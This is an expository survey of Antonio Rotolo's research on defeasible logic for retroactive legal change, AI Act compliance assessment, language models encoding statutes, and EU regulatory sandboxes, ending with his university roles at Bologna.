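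Deleting the rule and then adding back the conclusions that ought to survive avoids that last problem, but retroactivity remains difficult. A change that takes effect from yesterday cannot always be handled by restoring yesterday's system, making the change, and repeating whatever happened since. Governatori and Rotolo give a small counterexample. A system T0 contains only the fact A. The next step adds A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C with effect in T0, and the step after that removes A ⇒ B, also with effect in T0. There are now different versions of T0, but a single sequence of systems has room for only one.

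### Two timelines

They treat a legal system as a series of versions over time, which they call repositories, and give each version its own timeline of the past and future as they stand under that version. A retroactive annulment in 2007 leaves the 2006 version untouched and creates a 2007 version whose entry for 2006 is different. The tenant was therefore entitled to her house in 2006 under the law as it stood in 2006, but not under the law as it stands in 2007.

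Describing a real statute can require still more dates. Tamargo and colleagues distinguish when a norm exists, when it is in force, when it can be applied, and when its effects hold. Italy enacted its 2018 budget law on 23 December 2017, and the law came into force on 1 January 2018. One of its paragraphs became applicable only a year later, while another has tax effects that reach back to December 2017.

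Database designers make a similar distinction between valid time, when something holds, and transaction time, when someone recorded it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on AI systems that retrieve legal texts, argues that legal knowledge needs both. Governatori and Rotolo add a way to reason with the two timelines, so that a program can derive which rights and duties hold from each point of view.

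In Part II, Governatori and Rotolo label each rule with the time it is in force and the version it belongs to. Rules and conclusions are also either persistent, meaning that they continue until something ends them, or transient, meaning that they hold for one instant. A hypothetical tax law shows the labels at work. If a person's taxable income for the previous year exceeds $100,000 at 31 January, the top marginal rate, computed at 28 February, is 50%:

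(Threshold at 31 January ⇒ 50% at 28 February), in force from 1 January.

An employee's last salary payment arrives on 4 January and takes her over the threshold. Being over the threshold is persistent, so it still holds on 31 January. Suppose she lodges her tax return on 20 January. The rule came into force on 1 January and nobody has changed it, so it persists to the 20th and her rate is 50%. On 15 February the legislature changes the rule:

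(Threshold at 31 January ⇒ 30% at 28 February), in force from 15 February.

If she lodges her return after that date, her rate is 30%. Her income and both dates inside the rule are unchanged, and only the rule in force at the time of the derivation is different. If the legislature thinks it unfair to charge early filers more, it could put the 30% rule in force from 1 January. In the new version of the law, a return lodged on 20 January would get 30%, while the January version would still show that 50% was correct when she filed.

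### Rules that produce rules

Laws change because other laws allow someone to change them. Governatori and Rotolo represent this with meta-rules, whose conclusions are themselves rules. An invented example for the tax case is that if parliament passes the amendment, the 30% rule is in force from 15 February.

Before a program uses a rule, it must now prove, in the usual three phases, that the rule is in force with exactly the content the program would apply. Anything that would give the rule different content at the same time is a counterargument. If two amendments rewrite the same section differently and neither takes priority over the other, the program can't derive either version.

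*Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, a 2005 forerunner of this research that Rotolo wrote with Governatori, Palmirani and others, lists the possible conflicts between annulments, substitutions and derogations. For example, an annulment conflicts with a substitution in the same rule only if both take effect at the same instant.

### Void rules and empty rules

In the formal definitions in Part II, abrogation sets a rule to void (⊥) and annulment sets it to empty (∅). Tamargo and colleagues explain that a void rule still exists but its link has neither premises nor a conclusion, so it produces nothing. An empty rule has no link at all, so there is no rule.

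This matters because a defeasible conclusion carries over from one version of the law to the next only if the rule behind it still exists in the later version. A void rule meets this condition, but an empty one does not. *Back to the future*, a 2007 paper by Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, had already explored which conclusions should persist, but a full technical treatment of annulment came only with Part II.

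Governatori and Rotolo illustrate it with four rules and the facts a, c and f. Their letters have no meaning, but the housing case supplies one:

- r1: a ⇒ b (an income below 5,000 euros makes a person needy)
- r2: b, c ⇒ d (a needy person on the waiting list has a right to a council house)
- r3: d ⇒ e (a person with that right pays no waste charge)
- r4: f ⇒ e (a person over 75 pays no waste charge)

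In version 1, b, d and e all follow. Version 2 removes r1 with effect from the time the tenant acquired her rights. If this is an abrogation, r1 becomes void and the conclusions already drawn carry over.

If it is an annulment, r1 becomes empty and b no longer carries over. But d still would, because nobody has revoked r2 and its premises held when the right arose. Governatori and Rotolo therefore add markers that trace the damage, with ann(b) meaning that b is annulled:

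1. The annulment establishes ann(b).
2. Together, c and ann(b) establish ann(d), which triggers a defeater against d. The right to the house is gone.
3. From ann(d) a further rule supports ann(e), which would trigger a defeater against e.
4. Since r4 reaches e from f without using anything annulled, f supports ¬ann(e), and this rule is stronger than the one for ann(e). The defeater against e never applies, and r4 still proves e.

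| Conclusion | Version 1 | r1 abrogated | r1 annulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| b (needy) | Holds | Holds | Falls |
| d (council house) | Holds | Holds | Falls |
| e (no waste charge) | Holds through r3 and r4 | Holds | Holds through r4 |

The earlier contraction of belief sets failed on exactly this pattern, a conclusion with one annulled source and one sound one.

The effects of abrogation are less settled. In the table, the tenant is still needy after r1 is abrogated, so a new rule giving needy people medical aid would cover her, which the jurists wanted to avoid. One way to get their result is to label "needy" as transient and the right to the house as persistent, so that she keeps the house without being needy in 2007. A lawyer has to choose these labels, which the logic can then represent.

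### Belief revision returns

Governatori and Rotolo published a journal version of this work in 2010. In the same year, Rotolo partly changed his mind. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (Rotolo 2010), he recalls the earlier argument that belief and base revision cannot handle retroactive changes, then shows that base revision can capture significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and derogation "under some restrictions". Some legal changes therefore do not need the full apparatus of two timelines. This result does not fix the contraction that raised everyone's taxes, because that contraction worked on sets of conclusions rather than on rules.

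Governatori studied a narrower kind of revision without Rotolo. A citizen cannot repeal a law but can argue about which of two laws prevails. In an example from *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), the Italian army rejects Charlie because an article of the constitution outranks the statute he relies on. His lawyer replies that the statute should prevail because it is more specific. This argument changes only the superiority relation between the rules, while the facts and the rules themselves stay the same. Deciding whether such a change can produce a desired outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The operators they studied satisfy only some of the AGM postulates.

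Rotolo's later work with Luciano Tamargo, Diego Martinez and others builds time directly into belief revision. In *Temporalised belief revision in the law* (2017), they attach time intervals to norms. When a new norm contradicts an old one, their operator may shorten the old norm's interval instead of deleting the norm. For example, if a norm is effective from 2001 to 2008 and a contrary norm takes effect from 2006, the old norm remains effective from 2001 to 2005.

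In a longer example from the 2021 survey, people unemployed from 1980 to 1983 get a tax exemption from 1984 to 1986. A new government revokes it for 1985 and 1986, a deal with the unions restores it for 1985, and the legislature finally abolishes it for both years. The right outcome is an exemption for 1984 alone, so a rule limited to that year should replace the original.

Moguillansky, Martinez and colleagues (2024), including Rotolo, extend the method in *An approach to temporalised legal revision through addition of literals* to changes that arrive as a single dated statement. Their operator restores consistency by removing conflicting norms or changing the intervals in which those norms are in force or produce effects. They also prove a representation theorem linking the operator's construction to a list of postulates for rational change. The 2008 definitions of abrogation and annulment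 had no such list. However, the interval method does not reason directly with defeasible rules. According to the survey, the 2017 line of work focuses on the dates of norms and does not address how the law regulates its own changes.

### Which changes are lawful?

That omission matters because an attempt to change the law can fail. King, Dignum and Jonker raised this objection to Governatori and Rotolo's model in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (2016). A vote counts as a change in the law only in the right context, and earlier changes may have altered that context. They argue that the defeasible model neglects this interdependence because its meta-rules can depend only on a single state of affairs, not on past versions of the law or on what a proposed change would do.

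Their main example is a British law of 2008 that retroactively taxed residents who were partners in foreign businesses. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids making people criminals retroactively. To apply that ban, one has to work out what the past would look like under the new law and compare it with the past under the old one. King and colleagues built a system that does this. When their simulated government retroactively restores an old tax rule, a partner in a Jersey business owes tax for a year in which he had owed none. With the human rights limit added, the restoration fails. (They treat a new tax debt as criminalisation, which simplifies the law a good deal.)

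One change can also undo another. In a second example, parliament orders that new fences be painted white, and someone builds a fence. The monarch retroactively cancels the order. Parliament then retroactively removes the monarch's power to cancel rules, so the cancellation fails and the fence must be painted after all.

The objection is partly too strong, because the 2005 forerunner explicitly treats norms that modify other norms as counts-as rules. But Governatori and colleagues did not give those rules conditions about the hypothetical effects of an amendment, and the human rights case needs such conditions. King and colleagues admit that they can leave out any rule that permits retroactive change but cannot state a rule that forbids it, such as the ban on ex post facto laws in the US Constitution.

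Rotolo and his co-authors have since worked on rules that prohibit other rules. In *Deontic meta-rules*, Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues (2023) allow a meta-rule to conclude that a certain rule cannot exist. They cite Article 27 of the Italian Constitution, under which no norm may prescribe capital punishment. A meta-rule can also make it obligatory to enact a rule, as when a European directive requires member states to legislate. Reparation chains apply to these obligations too, so a legislature that fails to enact the required rule may then be obliged to enact a stricter one.

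It is harder to say whether permissions to legislate conflict. Suppose a constitution permits parliament to make something compulsory and also permits it to forbid the same thing. On one view there is no conflict, since parliament need not do either. On another, a rational constitution would not permit two incompatible laws. Olivieri and colleagues define a "simple" logic for the first view and a "cautious" one for the second, without choosing between them.

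They also give algorithms, which earlier work on meta-rules for norm change lacked. In the worst case, computing all the conclusions takes time proportional to the fifth power of the theory's size, so doubling the theory can multiply the time by 32, compared with 2 for plain defeasible logic. To limit the computation time, they allow a rule inside a meta-rule but no meta-rule inside another, so the model cannot represent the repeal of the monarch's power to repeal. They also leave time to future work. The 2008 model includes the two timelines, but its computational complexity is not known.

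### Recent work by other groups

Much recent work on changing law concerns how to store it and whether AI models can follow it. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) describes a database that keeps each version of a norm as a separate item. An amendment is an event, with its own date and author, that ends one version and creates the next. A program that applied the two-timeline model to real statutes would need such records as input, and would still have to work out whether a tenancy survives the amendment.

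*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) gives each norm a time stamp and resolves conflicts between norms by comparing their age and how much behaviour they cover. The stamps show which of two norms is newer, but a norm created today with effect from last year needs a second date.

*CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on Korean law, comes closest to the tenant's problem. A model reads a summary of a judgment and a description of a later change in the law, then chooses when a similar conclusion would be possible. Each answer combines the date of the illegal act with the date of the trial. Like the two timelines, the task separates the time of the events from the time when a court looks back on them.

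## The EU AI Act, regulatory sandboxes and Rotolo's research leadership

The EU's AI Act, which changed before most of its duties applied, sorts AI systems into four classes, from minimal to unacceptable risk. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in education, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Sandbox Configurator* that these duties concern transparency, data governance, human oversight and robustness. The organisation that develops a system, called the provider, must also assess whether the system conforms to the Act before putting it on the market.

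According to the IT company GFT (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments approved in June 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems must comply by 2 December 2027, and systems built into other regulated products by 2 August 2028. In Tamargo and colleagues' terms, these norms already exist but nobody can apply them yet.

### Automating a rights assessment

Rotolo has written about the Act with Governatori and Claudio Novelli, a colleague at Bologna. Their paper *Automating Business Process Compliance for the EU AI Act* (2023) outlines how software could help with one of the Act's requirements, the fundamental rights impact assessment, but does not translate the Act's articles into rules. A deployer (an organisation that uses a high-risk system) must carry out this assessment before putting the system to use. The European Parliament added the duty to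 the draft in 2023 as Article 29a, which covered all deployers. The adopted Act keeps it as Article 27 but limits it mainly to public bodies and private firms that provide public services.

Novelli and colleagues want the assessment to follow a standard process, as data protection assessments do, and to cover both legal obligations and the balancing of values. They also want the software to be transparent, so they reject machine learning for this job. A machine-learning system used in the assessment might also count as high-risk and need its own assessment.

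Novelli and colleagues rely, for the legal obligations, on the run-by-run checker that Governatori and Rotolo developed for company processes. That checker needs a process model, which a machine-learning system usually lacks. They suggest using process mining to reconstruct an approximate model from the activity logs that the Act requires high-risk systems to keep. An expert would then annotate each task with its effects.

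This solution has a timing problem, because the assessment must come before deployment, when a new system has no operating logs. The deployer would have to use logs from trials or from another organisation. Logs also contain only what has already happened, so the reconstructed model could omit a rare violation, and the checker would then wrongly find that every run complies.

For the balancing of values, they reuse the operator ⊗ to rank values instead of obligations. A rule of the form

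a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ v₁ ⊗ v₂ ⊗ v₃

means that in the context a₁, …, aₙ the value v₁ matters most, then v₂, then v₃. Further rules determine which values the system promotes or demotes in that context. The software then computes a "degree of value compliance". A promoted value adds 1 divided by its position in the ranking, and a demoted value subtracts the same amount. If several rankings apply, the software adds up the results. The deployment is optimal if no alternative scores higher or if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

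Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to decide which emergency patients to see first. (The example is invented.)

- emergencyDepartment ⇒ health ⊗ equality ⊗ privacy
- fasterTriage ⇒ Promotes(health)
- sharesRecords ⇒ Demotes(privacy)

The system scores 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. If it also ranks patients who speak little Italian too low, it demotes equality, and the score falls to 1 − 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. With a threshold of 1/2, only the first version passes.

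People supply nearly everything that decides the outcome. The assessment's developers choose the ranking, or extract it from the EU's registry of AI systems or from legal practice. Someone also has to write the rules for promotion and demotion and set the threshold.

The arithmetic is harder to defend. The score depends only on the rank of each value, so a small leak of patient data lowers it as much as the publication of every record. Demoting the top value subtracts 1 point, while promoting the second, third and fourth values adds 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 1.08. A hospital system that harmed health could therefore have a positive score. A rule rejecting any system that demotes the top value would prevent this, but Novelli and colleagues do not include one.

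### Fixed categories or risk scenarios

The 2023 paper builds on a model of AI risk from *Taking AI Risks Seriously*, published the same year by Novelli, Federico Casolari, Rotolo, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. As Novelli and colleagues summarise it, the main objection to the Act is that it classifies systems by their area of use, which treats values like technical standards and fixes the balance between them before anyone has looked at the circumstances.

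Their alternative adapts a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in which risk has three determinants. A hazard is a possible source of harm, exposure is what the hazard could affect, and vulnerability is whatever makes the exposed people or things easier to harm. The likelihood of harm depends on what drives the hazard and on responses such as preventive measures, while its severity depends on all three determinants. The assessor then weighs the resulting risk against the rights and values that the system promotes.

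A triage system is less risky in a hospital where a nurse reviews every ranking than in one where nobody does, and riskier where many patients belong to groups missing from its training data, but the Act classifies it as high-risk in all these hospitals. Novelli and colleagues argue that without a judgment of proportionality, compliance could become too expensive for deployers and providers, and Europe could lose the benefits of useful systems.

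With fixed categories, a firm can look up its duties before estimating anything, and a regulator can check the answer. That advantage is missing from this argument. Under the scenario model, the class depends on estimates of likelihood and severity, often made by a firm that would save money if the estimates were low. The model is also not yet part of the proposed software, because the formula for value compliance includes neither likelihood nor severity.

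### The cost of encoding law by hand

Someone has to write the Act as rules before anyone can check a system against it. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) trained participants to encode legal texts in defeasible deontic logic and measured how long the encoding took. They use the results to predict coding time from the coder's legal knowledge and familiarity with the method, the length of the text, and how deeply it refers to other provisions.

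One participant encoded Article 575 of the Italian criminal code, which punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison, or with life if the killer used poison or planned the crime. Leaving out the rule on premeditation, the encoding is:

- ⇒O ¬death ⊗ basic_punishment
- basic_punishement ⇒ imprisonment := 21years
- poisonous_means ⇒O ¬death ⊗ life_imprisonment

In the test case, Mario kills his abusive brother with arsenic, and Cristani and colleagues conclude that he must go to prison for life. The printed rules do not quite give this result, because both chains apply to Mario and nothing makes the two punishments conflict, so both become obligatory. The second rule also misspells its premise as "basic_punishement", which a program would treat as an unrelated term. The chains treat prison as a repair for the killing rather than as a punishment.

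The method can catch such mistakes because the coder decides each test case by hand, runs the same case through the reasoning software, and investigates any difference. Cristani and colleagues also recommend a shared glossary, because coders on a team tend to use different words for the same concept.

Coders disagree about more than vocabulary. In an earlier experiment by Witt, Governatori and others, three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, first independently and then with an agreed list of terms.

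| Agreement between coders | Independently | With agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | About 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

Even when they shared a vocabulary, the coders wrote rules with the same meaning only about a quarter to half of the time. Some of the difference is style, since one coder may use two rules where another uses one. But a company that hired two teams to encode the AI Act could not assume that the teams' checkers would give the same verdicts.

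### Language models as coders

The figures in that table come from *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), in which Horner, Mateis, Governatori and colleagues, not including Rotolo, tested whether language models could do the encoding. They used 22 passages from the Australian telecoms code that deal with complaints. Governatori had already tried out Regorous on this code. They prompted the models to define the terms, work out the if-then structure, identify obligations and permissions, and write the rules, and they included three worked examples in the prompt.

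Horner and colleagues compared the output with an expert encoding of 69 terms and 52 rules. A generated rule matched fully if its premises and conclusion had the same meaning as those of an expert rule. Precision is the share of generated rules that matched, and recall is the share of expert rules that the model reproduced. The scores below come from an earlier version of the paper. The revised version adds newer models, a step for refining the rules and a stricter count of errors.

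| Model and method | Rules generated | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one passage at a time | 47 | 31 | 66.0% | 59.6% |
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| o4-mini, all passages together | 47 | 36 | 76.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 45 | 36 | 80.0% | 69.2% |

Fine-tuning means further training on examples, which here were 44 other passages from the code. One round improved the results, but later rounds made them worse, a sign that the model was memorising its examples. All the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly. An older language-processing system by Dragoni, Governatori and others had found 24 expert rules on the same clauses, with a precision of 58.5%. Its recall can't be compared with that of the newer models, because Dragoni's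 team counted 36 rules in the expert encoding and Horner's team counted 52.

The best recall, 69%, is higher than the agreement between the human coders, although the texts were different and the models had examples in the experts' style to copy. The scoring is also too harsh in places. For example, one clause protects both customers who dislike the timeframe for their complaint and those who want urgent treatment, but the expert encoding covers only the first group. Some models wrote rules for both, and the extra rules counted as errors.

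The models also made real errors. They often gave one concept several names, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", which a reasoner treats as different concepts. When Horner and colleagues supplied a list of earlier terms, the models reused them in the wrong places. The models also mishandled cross-references. For example, a company may close a complaint with the customer's consent or if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a term for "clause (c) complied with", but no rule established it, so that ground for closing a complaint could never apply.

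Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation because it rarely occurs in these passages, but even a single entry can be decisive. In one worked example in the prompt, certain companies must not disclose personal information about a complaint, but must disclose it if the telecoms ombudsman asks. Unless one rule is ranked above the other, they block each other, as the rules about ambulances in the park did, and a company that receives the ombudsman's request has no duty to answer it.

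These models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But Steffes and Sasdelli (2026) found that GPT-5 and two other models still could not reliably formalise negated conditionals. For example, "It is not the case that if a tenant pays late, she must leave" means in ordinary English that paying late does not oblige her to leave. A literal translation into classical logic also asserts that she did pay late.

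A better language model would still have to choose between defensible readings of a statute. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, argue that every formalisation contains implicit choices whose consequences are hard to foresee, especially when a language model makes them. They compare encodings of a provision by the decisions each one produces in individual cases, so a lawyer who cannot read the formulas can still judge whether a decision is right.

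Using a language model in this way need not conflict with the ban on machine learning that Novelli and colleagues propose for rights assessments. If the model only drafts rules and lawyers test them before use, the software that applies them is as transparent as before. Testing is the weak point, because lawyers won't notice a mistaken rule if no test case triggers it.

### Regulatory sandboxes and EUSAiR

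A firm that is unsure how the AI Act applies to its product can develop or test it in a regulatory sandbox, under a regulator's supervision and with its guidance. Buscemi and colleagues write that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016, for financial firms, and that more than 70 jurisdictions had them by the early 2020s. Article 57 of the AI Act, as adopted, required every EU member state to have at least one for AI by 2 August 2026. Participation is voluntary, and the core services are free for start-ups and small firms.

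Participants get help with classifying their system, interpreting unclear provisions and preparing for the conformity assessment. They may test the system in real conditions, and the authority may temporarily relax some duties, such as documentation, if this does not endanger fundamental rights. At the end they receive a report they can use as evidence in later audits, but it is not a certificate of conformity, and participants remain liable for harm during tests. The main benefit is therefore advice, and its value depends on how well the authority knows the law and the technology. When Buscemi and colleagues wrote, authorities had no official technical guidelines or harmonised standards to follow.

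Rotolo coordinates EUSAiR, a two-year project funded by the European Commission to support regulatory sandboxes for AI. According to Unibo Magazine, he does so as a member of ICSC, Italy's national supercomputing centre, which leads the project. The partners include the universities of Bologna, Florence and Turku, Haaga-Helia University of Applied Sciences, the Italian cybersecurity agency, three supercomputing centres and an association of small digital firms. EUSAiR lists Bologna as the leader of its work on training.

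The project ran pilots from October 2025 to April 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, developers of any size could apply with a short description of their system and the legal problem it raised. They then had a one-hour meeting with the team and could ask for advice or for testing in a digital environment. Regulators could also take part to improve their own procedures. Participation was free, and EUSAiR claimed no rights over the products. The page is a call for applicants, so the benefits it lists, such as early warning of legal risks, are aims rather than results.

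Buscemi and colleagues, who are designing software for assembling technical tests in a sandbox, have adopted EUSAiR's phases for a firm's time there. They also use its distinction between a basic sandbox, which offers legal guidance, and an extended one, which adds tests of accuracy, bias or security.

Neither the Commission nor Unibo Magazine mentions defeasible logic in connection with EUSAiR, but the two lines of work could still help each other. A compliance checker needs someone with authority to decide whether, for example, a nurse's brief look at a ranking counts as human oversight. In a sandbox, a regulator can decide this before the product is on sale.

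### Rotolo's posts at Bologna and beyond

Rotolo was Bologna's Vice Rector for Research from 2015 to 2021, and he coordinates its doctorate in Law, Science and Technology. He also heads Alma AI, the university's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence. Michela Milano, who directed the institute in its first year, described it in a 2021 University of Bologna interview, *Artificial intelligence*, as a way to connect more than 500 staff and doctoral students who worked on AI in separate departments.

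The institute has eight units, whose subjects range from the foundations of AI to health, industry and education. The unit for law and governance grew out of CIRSFID, the research centre where Rotolo was a postdoc from 2000 to 2002. It studies, among other things, how to check whether behaviour complies with the law and how to keep new regulations from conflicting with old ones. Monica Palmirani, who worked with Governatori and Rotolo on norm change in 2005, directs the unit, according to the University of Bologna's *Organisation*. A council of the director, the deputy and the unit heads helps run the institute.

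Rotolo probably succeeded Milano as director between February 2025 and 24 June 2026, but the exact date is unclear. His CV gives 2023–2025 for both his time as head and his time as deputy head. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Bologna come piattaforma globale* (2025), a conference programme from February 2025, lists Milano as director, and the University of Bologna's *Seminario La bussola della ricerca* (2026) lists Rotolo as director for an event on 24 June 2026.

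Since 2023, Rotolo and Floridi have jointly led the ICSC centre's board for ethics and data governance and a group there that studies the effects of high-performance computing on society. That group's projects cover methods for assessing AI risk and the impact of AI on human knowledge, competence and memory.

Several of the research projects on his CV are closer to his work on logic. In 1999–2000 he led a project on the defeasibility of normative reasoning, and in 2002 he worked on a European project about a logical framework for ethical behaviour among agents in electronic markets. According to the University of Bologna, he was also its scientific coordinator from 2016 to 2019 for MIREL, a European project on extracting rules from legal texts and reasoning with them.
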